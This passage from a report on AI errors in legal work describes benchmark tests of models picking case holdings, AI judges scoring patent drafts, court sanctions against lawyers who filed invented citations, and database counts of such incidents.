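One difficulty in checking holdings is that a model choosing among several possible cases for a legal point may pick the closest one even when none supports the point. *Commit or Abstain?* measured this in October 2026 with CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from US court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short note on what the cited case held. Each CaseHOLD question leaves out that note, and the model has to choose the missing holding from five options.

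The test added a sixth option to the original five, stating that none of them was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, it also replaced the true holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. In one question, where a court had cited *In re Bernal* after declining to create a remedy that looked better in hindsight, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding.

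The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and OpenAI's old GPT-4o-mini did worst. The test also covered four "decision models", a type introduced in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the questions that had no right one. It also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a right holding, compared with under 8% for every generative model.

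These figures probably do not describe the strongest models. Most of the generative models tested were cheap, and all of those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting above none. The task also differs from real checking, because the models saw only the passage citing the case and had to infer or recall what the cited opinion said. The results therefore reflect how readily a model answers "none of these" more than how well it can read a case.

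#### Making two models agree

The test then paired Gemini with a decision model called pplx-decider. It accepted Gemini's answer only when both models chose the same option, and sent every disagreement to a person.

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 785 | 780 |
| Wrong holding accepted | 184 | 94 |
| Sent for review although a listed holding was right | 30 | 127 |

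Wrong citations fell by half, and the second model added only about 1% to the computing cost. But a person had to review 97 more questions that had a right answer on the list, or about one for each wrong citation avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary lookup, and in a court filing it is usually far worse. The last row omits the questions that went to review and had no right answer, so the reviewer's full workload would be heavier.

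The pairing works because both models answer the same closed question separately and a person settles every disagreement. Mitchell also used two AI tools, but he had no such rule. He gave the second tool the first one's results, and nobody compared either tool's results with the documents.

Models that agree can still share a mistake, as all six generative models did with *Bernal*, and 94 wrong citations in 1,000 passed both models. Stricter settings can cut the rate further. When the test counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best setting for most pairs brought wrong citations down to about 2% or less but sent more than half of the questions to a person. A firm that wants almost no errors would still have to do much of the checking by hand.

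### AI judges of patent drafts

A patent application has few citations to look up, so software that checks one has to judge its quality more directly. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. AI systems wrote more than 100 patent drafts from ten scientific reports. A separate AI judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities, repeating the scoring five times and averaging the results.

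The drafting model could also use the judge's criticisms to revise its drafts. Drafts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote at its fastest setting averaged 5.43 at first and 6.71 after four rounds of revision with the judge's comments, compared with 6.33 when the model was only told to improve the draft. But the same judge wrote the comments and scored the revisions, so the gain does not show that a patent lawyer would prefer the revised drafts.

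A patent attorney independently scored 22 of the drafts to check how reliable the judge's scores were. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | AI score minus attorney's score |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (technical detail) | 0.62 | +3.41 |
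| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience before an examiner | 0.04 | +1.58 |

The AI judge was good at telling better figures from worse ones and fairly good at ranking technical detail. On the three qualities that depend most on legal judgment, its scores had almost no relation to the attorney's rankings. It also scored more generously than the attorney. On every quality except claim strength, the average size of the gap between their scores equals the average of the AI's score minus the attorney's, so the AI practically never scored a draft lower than the attorney did.

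The low correlation for claim strength is weaker evidence against the AI judge than it appears. Its scores differed from the attorney's by only about 0.3 points on average, so the two broadly agreed on how good the claims were. If most drafts had claims of similar quality, there was little to rank, and the correlation would be low even for a competent judge. With only 22 drafts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Only one attorney scored the drafts, and a second might have disagreed with the first as much as the AI did.

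The scores for disclosure are more worrying. The AI judge's score was more than three points out of ten higher than the attorney's, and technical detail missing from a specification cannot be added after filing. An inventor who revised a draft until the AI judge gave it a high score could file an application that an attorney would have sent back. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against treating a higher score from the judge as proof of a better draft.

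A narrower check may be more useful. In the bicycle lock example, the claim relied on a "cutting signature" that the specification never mentioned. A simple program could catch that kind of gap every time by searching the specification for each term in the claims. It would miss terms that the specification mentions but doesn't explain, so a person who understands the invention would still have to read those passages.

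### What courts and firms can use

The checkers with the longest record are citators, chiefly Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, which lawyers and court staff use to see how later decisions have treated a case. Free databases such as CourtListener cannot show whether a decision is still good law, so a checker built on one could confirm that a case exists, says what the brief claims and appears on the right page, without detecting that a higher court has since overruled it.

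Vendors say newer AI products can also check a draft's quotations and holdings. The independent evidence on such checks comes from research systems and general-purpose models, so neither the Princeton benchmark nor the CaseHOLD test gives an error rate for a commercial citation checker. Magesh and colleagues' 2024 tests of Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools measured how well they answered legal questions, not how well they checked drafts. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use their benchmark to test products before buying them. A buyer would need the results for each type of error, because a checker can score well overall and still miss nearly every wrong pincite. The number of false alarms on briefs without errors would matter just as much.

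Many firms cannot send client documents to an outside service because of confidentiality. *Commit or Abstain?* tested an alternative by training Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to copy Jev's probabilities. The training took about 90 minutes on one workstation and used only public court opinions. The copy answered 63.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for Jev, and it picked a holding in 31% of the questions where none was right. A firm could run the copy on its own computers at almost no cost, but it would reproduce Jev's mistakes as well as its caution.

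## What courts and disciplinary bodies have done

When reviewers and software both miss a false citation, the opponent or the judge may find it after filing. US courts have responded with penalties ranging from a warning to the loss of the case, and one lawyer lost the right to practice partly because she cited invented cases. The penalties varied partly with the number of false citations, but also with what the lawyer did after someone pointed out the errors and which legal powers the court used.

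### The powers and their tests

| Power | What the court has to find | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, when the judge acts alone | Bad faith in New York, conduct "akin to contempt" in Alabama, unreasonable conduct in Kansas | Impose a penalty no heavier than deterrence requires |
| Inherent power | Bad faith, or conduct that amounts to it | Reprimand or remove a lawyer, award fees, or end the case |
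| Section 1927 of the federal judicial code | A lawyer dragged out the case "unreasonably and vexatiously" | Make the lawyer pay the extra costs personally |
| Appellate discipline | Conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar, or a breach of court or ethics rules | Fine the lawyer, or suspend or disbar them from that court |
| State licensing | A breach of the state's ethics rules | Reprimand, suspend or disbar the lawyer |

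A court's inherent power comes from its need to control its own proceedings, and judges have claimed it for more than two hundred years. The Supreme Court's main decision on this power is *Chambers v. NASCO*, which the plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two* misquoted. Under *Chambers*, judges should use the power with restraint and rely on the ordinary rules when those are adequate.

A lawyer can act in bad faith without telling a lie. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the Southern District of New York explained that a court can infer bad faith from "conscious avoidance", when someone knows that a fact is probably true and avoids confirming it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama explained that reckless conduct must also be egregious enough to amount to bad faith.

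A fine usually goes to the court, while a fee award compensates the opponent. Under Rule 11 a judge can award fees only if the opponent asked for sanctions. Otherwise, the award must rest on section 1927 or the court's inherent power. A federal judge cannot revoke a lawyer's state license but can refer the lawyer to the state's regulators, who investigate separately and may take a year or more.

### Warnings and fines

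Manasco listed seven earlier cases in which judges had fined lawyers over AI errors. The fines ranged from $500 to the $5,000 imposed in *Mata*.

In *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac LLC*, in the Southern District of Indiana, Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore recommended a $15,000 fine for HoosierVac's lawyer, Rafael Ramirez, who had cited nonexistent cases in three briefs. Dinsmore could not find a decision called *In re Cook County Treasurer*, which Ramirez had cited in October 2024. When Dinsmore asked for the correct citation, Ramirez replied that he could not find the case either. Law360's *AI Fake Cite Sanction Reduced To $6,000 From $15,000 By Judge* (2025) reports that District Judge James Hanlon reduced the fine to $6,000. Hanlon rejected Ramirez's argument that the damage to his reputation had made further proceedings unnecessary.

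In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), Sylvia Noland's lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his appeal briefs and did not check the result. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were false. The California Court of Appeal fined him $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and had another copy sent to the State Bar. It published the opinion "as a warning" that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", a phrase that also appeared in an early version of California's SB 574.

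The court also found Noland's appeal frivolous, but it refused to make her lawyer pay the other side's legal fees. WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law library blog, quotes the court's explanation that the opposing lawyers had not reported the false citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* concludes that checking an opponent's citations is now "a form of financial self-defense".

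The refusal makes sense for the cost of exposing the fake cases, because the opposing lawyers did none of that work. It is harder to justify for the cost of answering a frivolous appeal, which the clients had to pay whether or not their lawyers noticed the fake cases. The ruling does give lawyers a reason to check, and a lawyer who reads an opponent's authorities before replying should find most invented cases anyway.

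Opponents who find the errors can recover the cost. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 decision that awarded fees to a plaintiff's lawyer for dealing with a defendant's false citations. The defendant could refile its motion without the invented cases but could not replace them with new authority or argument. Judge Robinson imposed a similar limit in *Lexos*. Without such a limit, a lawyer could file invented cases, let the opponent find them and then do the research.

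Some judges prefer penalties that change how the lawyer works. In *Parker v. Labat*, a January 2026 case in Charlotin's database, a federal judge in Georgia imposed two requirements instead of the fine a magistrate judge had recommended. The lawyer had to complete six hours of training and attach a sworn statement to every future filing in that court, confirming that the lawyer had personally checked every citation and quotation in the filing. The statement requires a new check for each filing, unlike a fine or the certificate that lawyers in Judge Starr's Texas court filed once per case.

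### Removal from the case

Judge Manasco decided in July 2025 that fines were not enough. In the case before her, a prisoner named Frankie Johnson had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Dunn's lawyers, from the large firm Butler Snow, filed two routine motions about when they could question Johnson under oath and what information he had to hand over. Johnson's lawyers reported that five of the citations in the motions seemed to be invented.

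Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and added the results to drafts by a colleague, William Cranford. Cranford checked the additions for typing and grammar mistakes, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, briefly scanned one of the motions and did not read the other.

Manasco had trouble finding a rule that these lawyers had broken. Rule 11 has not covered discovery motions since 1993, because its drafters expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct in such motions. But the discovery rules do not address false statements of law. Alabama's ethics rule on candor forbids only knowing falsehoods, and she doubted that it applied to lawyers who had not checked their citations. She was left with the court's inherent power, which required a finding of bad faith or its equivalent.

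She readily made that finding about Reeves, who had ignored warnings from courts and from his own firm. She also made it about Cranford and Lunsford, although neither knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT, because neither had checked the citations or asked anyone else to. This comes close to treating a failure to check as bad faith. Cranford had followed his group's normal practice, in which junior lawyers did not recheck citations their supervisors had added. But a rule that excused him would have excused nearly everyone in the case, since each lawyer assumed that another had checked.

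She released two other lawyers whose names were on the motions, because neither had worked on them. In *Lexos*, by contrast, Judge Robinson fined a senior lawyer who had not read the papers with his name on them. Courts therefore disagree about what a lawyer is responsible for when someone else files a document with that lawyer's name in the signature block.

Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She argued that removal fits the offense, because a lawyer who makes false statements in a case loses the chance to take part in it. She also wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." This second argument is weak, because those cases don't include the lawyers who checked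 their work for fear of a fine.

Butler Snow itself escaped sanctions. It had warned its lawyers about invented AI output in June 2023 and required written permission to use AI tools for research. After Judge Manasco's first order, it hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the lawyers' earlier work. Twenty-eight lawyers examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. Manasco assumed that Butler Snow's investigations had been extremely expensive, so the firm probably spent far more than the usual fine.

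### Loss of the case

*Flycatcher* is a trademark dispute between a toy company and a group of online sellers. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one seller, Affable Avenue, asked Judge Failla to dismiss the claims against it. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found at least 13 nonexistent cases in Feldman's brief and false quotations from eight real ones. He emailed Feldman a list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check his next draft, then falsely wrote that he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull told the court himself four days after his first email.

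Feldman's written explanation to Failla compared his work to that of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. It also credited *Mata* with a quotation that came from an article about the case. Failla warned him again. Three weeks later he submitted another brief, which cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The real *Himmelstein* decision, against a different company, was already in the other side's papers and in one of Feldman's earlier letters.

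At a hearing in August 2025, Feldman said he had run the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He knew he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library but said he had not had time to go. Like Brian Mitchell in the *Magpul* patent case, he had used software to check software's output and had not read the cases.

In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on its defenses. Courts in her circuit consider five factors before ending a case this way: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much harm the conduct caused, whether it formed a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. She found all five counted against Feldman and gave particular weight to his repeated filings after warnings.

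Failla also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, she ordered Feldman in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Feldman's conduct justified a severe penalty, but Affable bore the heaviest part of it. Failla wrote that she had considered whether a lesser sanction would be enough, but she did not explain why she could not remove Feldman and give Affable time to find another lawyer, as Manasco had done for Dunn six months earlier.

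### Discipline by appeals courts

In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), lawyers for three people seeking protection from deportation cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". ("LNU" stands for "last name unknown".) One of the lawyers, Mike Sethi, had signed the briefs, but unlicensed law school graduates had written the legal arguments. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds admitted that they did not normally check the citations in such drafts.

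Rounds noticed the two false citations while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported his points. At the argument, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI. Under further questioning, he conceded it was "possible" that someone had.

The judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practice before the Ninth Circuit for six months. They emphasized that the lawyers had broken the rules by signing and filing the briefs and then misleading the court, not by using AI. A quick admission might have led to a lighter penalty. Lawyers who discover an invented case must immediately tell the court and the opponent what kind of error it is and how it happened. Replacing the citation without comment is not enough, because the lawyer has already vouched, by signing,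 that the first case was real.

In this order, the Ninth Circuit itself misreported a source. It cited the study by Magesh and colleagues for hallucination rates of 17% for Westlaw's tool and 33% for Lexis's, but the study found the reverse. The error did not affect the result, but it shows that careful readers can miss a mismatch between a claim and its source, even in a document about misrepresented sources.

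Eric Nwaubani received a much lighter penalty in the Fourth Circuit's *In re Nwaubani* (2026). He had cited three nonexistent cases in an employment discrimination appeal, one of them for an argument that would have hurt his own client. He denied using AI and said he had meant to cite real cases with similar names. Those cases had little or nothing to do with the appeal, and one was about an injury at a horse farm.

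The Fourth Circuit requires "clear and convincing" evidence for discipline, a higher standard than the one for most civil claims. The court relied on a rule against conduct that seriously interferes with the administration of justice. Filing a brief that cites nonexistent cases breaks that rule regardless of where the cases came from, so the court did not have to prove their source. It publicly admonished Nwaubani but did not fine or suspend him.

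The two appeals courts' approaches help explain the difference. The Ninth Circuit found that Sethi and Rounds had knowingly misled it, and it imposed the suspension mainly for that. The Fourth Circuit made no finding about whether Nwaubani's denial was true. Its approach makes misconduct easier to establish, but it may let a lawyer who lies about using AI avoid the heavier penalty for lying.

### Patent office, state license and English regulators

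In *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*, the USPTO reprimanded Matos over a brief in his first trademark dispute. He admitted that he had found cases through blog posts and articles and had not read the decisions. Three did not exist, and others did not contain what he claimed. He said he had used AI to learn about the tribunal's procedures but not to draft the brief. The opponent listed several errors in October 2023, and Matos had not corrected them by the hearing in December. He later cooperated with investigators, accepted responsibility, and agreed to a public reprimand and two hours of training on AI.

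Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes the most severe professional penalty among these cases. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. She had cited four nonexistent cases in a security company's lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge ordered her to produce them or explain why she could not, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases before admitting that she had used AI. The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay it off at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

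The suspension is weak evidence of the discipline a lawyer would face for fake citations alone, because the complaint against Wilson covered five client matters and she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments. Most of that was a $625,000 malpractice judgment won by a couple she had represented in a roof dispute. The AI fine was about 1% of the total. This moderate fine became part of a much larger disciplinary case because she refused to admit the problem and failed to pay.

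English courts can imprison lawyers for contempt over false citations, a harsher penalty than any imposed in these US cases. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In one, a junior barrister for a homeless man had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a solicitor had filed research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The judges referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. They found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was so junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered.

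### What raises or lowers a penalty

| Case | What the lawyer did after the errors came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Benjamin v. Costco* | Certified that the cases were false and showed remorse | $1,000 |
| *Matos* | Left the errors uncorrected for about two months, then cooperated | Reprimand and training |
| *Nwaubani* | Denied using AI and offered irrelevant replacements | Public admonishment |
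| *Johnson* | Admitted the errors within days and apologized | Reprimand, removal and referral to the state bar |
| *LNU* | Blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| *Flycatcher* | Filed more false citations and gave evasive answers | Default judgment against the client, and nearly $39,000 in fees |

Denial, delay and repetition usually bring heavier penalties. The lawyer in *Benjamin*, described in Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), had used an AI tool once, and the judge cited her remorse when he set a low fine. A Florida appeals court was harsher in August 2026 with a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the court fined the lawyer and referred them to the state bar.

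Repaying the opponent's legal fees also helps. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 Wyoming case, the lawyers withdrew their motions and paid the other side's fees for responding before the judge decided on sanctions. The fines were between $1,000 and $3,000. Paying early also spares the opponent a later dispute over fees, like the one that followed *Flycatcher*.

*Johnson* does not fit the pattern. Reeves and his colleagues admitted the errors three days after the judge's first order, yet they received a harsher sanction than Nwaubani, who consistently denied using AI. Prompt admission improves a lawyer's chances of a lighter sanction, but the outcome still depends heavily on the judge. The cases also do not show the effect of honesty alone, because the lawyers who denied or delayed had often filed false citations more than once.

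Judges disagree about whether public embarrassment should reduce a sanction. Judge Castel took the publicity into account in *Mata*, but Judges Hanlon and Manasco refused to treat publicity as a reason for reducing sanctions. Castel's approach fits Rule 11 better, because the rule limits sanctions to what deterrence requires and bad publicity can deter. But it favors lawyers whose cases attract press coverage over lawyers who made the same mistake without it.

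Courts have been more consistent in rejecting the excuse that a real case supports the same point. Judge Manasco called such support "a stroke of pure luck" and feared that accepting the excuse would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law. The Ninth Circuit also rejected Sethi and Rounds's argument that the false citations concerned minor points. An invented citation leaves the court or the opponent to find a real authority before the judge can know that the point is sound.

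### People without lawyers

Courts often give self-represented litigants only a warning for filing false material. Charlotin's database has 26 US entries dated January 14 to 26, 2026, in which a self-represented person had done this. Thirteen ended with only a warning, and another five list no penalty. One person had to pay a $500 fine and another had to pay costs. The other six outcomes included struck filings and a recommendation to dismiss a case permanently. Of the 15 entries about US lawyers from the same days, only two ended with just a warning, although five listed no sanction or none yet. Some of these cases were still open.

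Courts are lenient with people who represent themselves partly because a court that uses its inherent power to impose sanctions has to find bad faith. Bad faith is harder to infer when a person has never used a legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent cases, and easier to infer after a warning. Courts also consider whether the person tried to correct the error. In a Florida case, *Massetti v. Greenspring Capital Management*, a magistrate judge recommended against sanctions because the plaintiff had no lawyer, had tried to correct the citations and had voluntarily dropped the case.

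A self-represented person cannot assume that a court will excuse every mistake. A decision published by the New York courts describes a litigant who cited a real case to show that courts excuse self-represented people who misunderstand local procedure. The judge pointed out that the cited case involved only companies.

In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, a federal judge in Montana ordered a self-represented plaintiff to file paper copies of every authority he cited. This is more practical than a fine, because a person who has to print each decision will usually discover which ones do not exist, at little cost beyond the printing. The method can fail, as it did in *Mata*, where Peter LoDuca answered a similar order with opinions that ChatGPT had written. It also does not show whether a real decision supports the argument.

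### Should clients suffer for a lawyer's error?

US courts generally treat a lawyer's acts as the client's own. Failla relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), in which the Supreme Court held that clients cannot avoid the consequences of what their chosen lawyer does or fails to do. The strongest reason for the rule is that somebody has to bear the consequences of the lawyer's mistake, and the opponent had no say in choosing the lawyer. Clients would also have less reason to replace a bad lawyer if they never suffered for the lawyer's mistakes.

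A wronged client's usual remedy is to sue the lawyer for malpractice, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that this is Affable's likely remedy. It can be slow and uncertain. A client generally has to prove that the case would have gone better with a competent lawyer, and then collect the money. Wilson's former clients won their malpractice case, but she still owed the judgment when Ohio suspended her.

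Clients have fared very differently in these cases. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Sethi's clients despite the false citations and disciplined the lawyers seven months later. Matos's client kept its trademark because the tribunal accepted one of his arguments. The plaintiff in *Lacey* lost her motion for documents. The first two cases show that judges can usually separate the merits of a case from the lawyer's conduct, which matters most when a client faces deportation.

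It is fairer to penalize clients for what they did themselves than for their lawyers' mistakes. In *LeTennier*, a case described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York appeals court fined only the lawyer for hallucinated citations, in the amount of $5,000. It also fined the lawyer and the client, who had personally filed several motions, $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

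Removing the lawyer usually harms the client less than a default judgment does, but it still burdens the client. Alabama's attorney general wanted to keep Lunsford, but Manasco removed Lunsford anyway. She paused the case for 30 days and noted that the state had other lawyers ready to take over. A small company like Affable might have had to pay a new lawyer to learn the case, or might not have found one.

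Courts could reduce this problem by making sure clients learn about the errors early. In *Noland*, *Johnson* and *LNU*, the judges ordered lawyers to inform their clients, but only when imposing the final sanction. Failla first ordered Feldman to explain himself in June 2025 and entered the default judgment more than seven months later. If a judge has the first order sent directly to the client, the client can change lawyers while the case can still be saved. A client who then keeps the lawyer has less reason to complain about sharing the penalty.

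## Whether review requirements have prevented harm

Courts penalize lawyers and write new rules partly to keep bad citations out of filings. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, which had grown to 2,334 entries by late November 2026, more than half of them from that year.

### How a case enters the record

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on AI errors in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) explains that Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. To qualify, a decision must discuss AI use in more than a passing reference and find or imply that a party relied on invented material. Charlotin makes an exception for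 some decisions that involve unconfirmed allegations of AI use.

Each entry in the list is a decision, not a filing or a citation, and many record only a warning. A few may be duplicates. In January 2026, the list included one Maryland case twice, with the same date but two spellings of the defendant's name.

The table gives the US entries by year of decision. The totals and the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026). The lawyers' figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Vaquill, a legal data company that counted the entries in the database's downloadable file.

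| Year | All US entries | Lawyers | Self-represented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | At most 7 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | At most 23 |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 308 |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 256 | 405 |

By October 12, 2026, Vaquill had counted 361 US entries involving lawyers for 2026, compared with 207 for all of 2025. Part of the jump after 2024 is because nobody could refer cases to Charlotin before April 2025, so he had to find the earlier decisions after the fact.

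The worldwide count has fallen during 2026, from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

The most recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and late November, and at most 117 of those date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were earlier decisions. Decisions also lag behind filings. The Kansas lawyers in *Lexos* filed their papers in July 2025, and Judge Robinson sanctioned them in 2026.

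Courts seem to notice invented cases much more often than misrepresented ones. Charlotin lists 41 US entries about lawyers or self-represented people from January 14 to 26, 2026. Of these, 38 involve at least one invented case, 12 a misrepresented case and 10 a false quotation. In the test on Colombian law, by contrast, models cited real provisions that did not support the claim nearly 30 times as often as they cited nonexistent ones. That ratio may not apply to case law, but a gap this large suggests that most misrepresentations go unrecorded.

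The mix of errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February 2026 remark by the Fifth Circuit that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. If models get better at naming real cases, the count could fall while harder-to-spot errors become more common.

Canada's count is smaller but has grown similarly. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify an authority, and found seven decisions from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Judges flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases in these 111 decisions. The courts found or presumed that AI was the source in 82 of the decisions, and 87 involved self-represented litigants.

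In 54 of the Canadian decisions, the judge did not identify the fake cases. If all 211 identified fake cases came from the other 57 decisions, those decisions averaged nearly four each. At that rate, the total for all 111 decisions would exceed 400. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but anyone can repeat his searches.

Lee (2026), a barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by October 2026. He provisionally classifies 64% as involving litigants without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often.

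### Four factors behind the count

The number of recorded cases is the product of four factors:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with an error × share of faulty drafts that review misses × share of faulty filings that someone detects and records.

The table uses made-up numbers to show how the count can move in the opposite direction from the quality of review.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
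|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Drafts with an error | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Faulty drafts that review misses | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Faulty filings that reach a court | 10,000 | 15,000 | 12,500 |
| Faulty filings detected and recorded | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 600 | 375 |

In year 2, review misses a quarter of faulty drafts instead of half, but recorded cases triple because people use AI much more and courts notice more errors. Faulty filings also rise from 10,000 to 15,000, though they would have reached 30,000 without the improvement in review. In year 3, better models make fewer errors, so the count falls even though review again misses half of faulty drafts.

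### What researchers know about each factor

AI use has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. This use includes work that never reaches a court.

In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through software that detects AI-written text. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), the software flagged 0.1% of the complaints from 2019 to 2022, 3.5% of those from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The very low rate before ChatGPT suggests that false alarms are rare. With only 200 complaints per year, though, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be from about 13% to 24%.

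*The New Pro Se* (2026) analyzes about 2.8 million federal civil filings and finds that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves also rose, from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterward. Complaints that appeared to be AI-written cited more authorities and came disproportionately from first-time filers. More citations create more chances for an invented one, and first-time filers are less likely to know that AI can invent them.

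These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in cases comes from greater use of AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of complaints flagged as AI-written tripled, but US entries about self-represented people rose at least thirteenfold. Something else must also have changed, and one obvious possible cause is that systematic collection began in April 2025. From 2025 to 2026, the flagged share rose 1.7-fold and the yearly rate of entries rose about 2.3-fold, so greater use could explain a much larger share of this later rise. The comparison is loose because the database also covers state courts and documents other than complaints.

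The error rate in drafts depends on the model, and courts rarely learn which model a filer used. Of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, only 117 name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers. So it is hard to tell whether most filers used a free chatbot like those Liu and colleagues tested or one of the stronger models that rarely invented a source in the Thai tests.

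Hardly anyone has measured the share of errors that review misses, which is the most important factor here. The nearest evidence comes from firms that rechecked their own work after a scandal. Butler Snow's outside lawyers found no other invented citations in 330 filings, but all of these came from one large firm's lawyers, and it is unclear how many involved AI. The same result in a random sample of AI-assisted filings would suggest that fewer than about 1% contain invented citations (a common rule of thumb divides three by the sample size). A proper audit of review would also need the original AI drafts, because a filing without errors may have come from a draft that had none.

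Detection of AI errors varies by court. In early June 2026, the UNC Law Library found 889 US decisions with a warning about suspected fake citations on Lexis, 797 on Westlaw and 1,058 in Charlotin's database. Only about 340 of Charlotin's cases came from state courts, although state courts handle roughly 20 million civil cases a year and federal courts had 633,000 pending in 2025. Unless AI errors are much rarer in state courts, most of the errors made there are never recorded.

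New checking software can also raise the count even if filings do not change. In one Kansas case, the judge did not decide whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin reports that his checking tool found at least two examples.

### Do filers comply, and do penalties deter them?

The clearest evidence on compliance comes from Canada's Federal Court, which tells parties to declare AI-generated content. The court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) says the declaration is only meant to notify the court and the other parties. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained one, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*.

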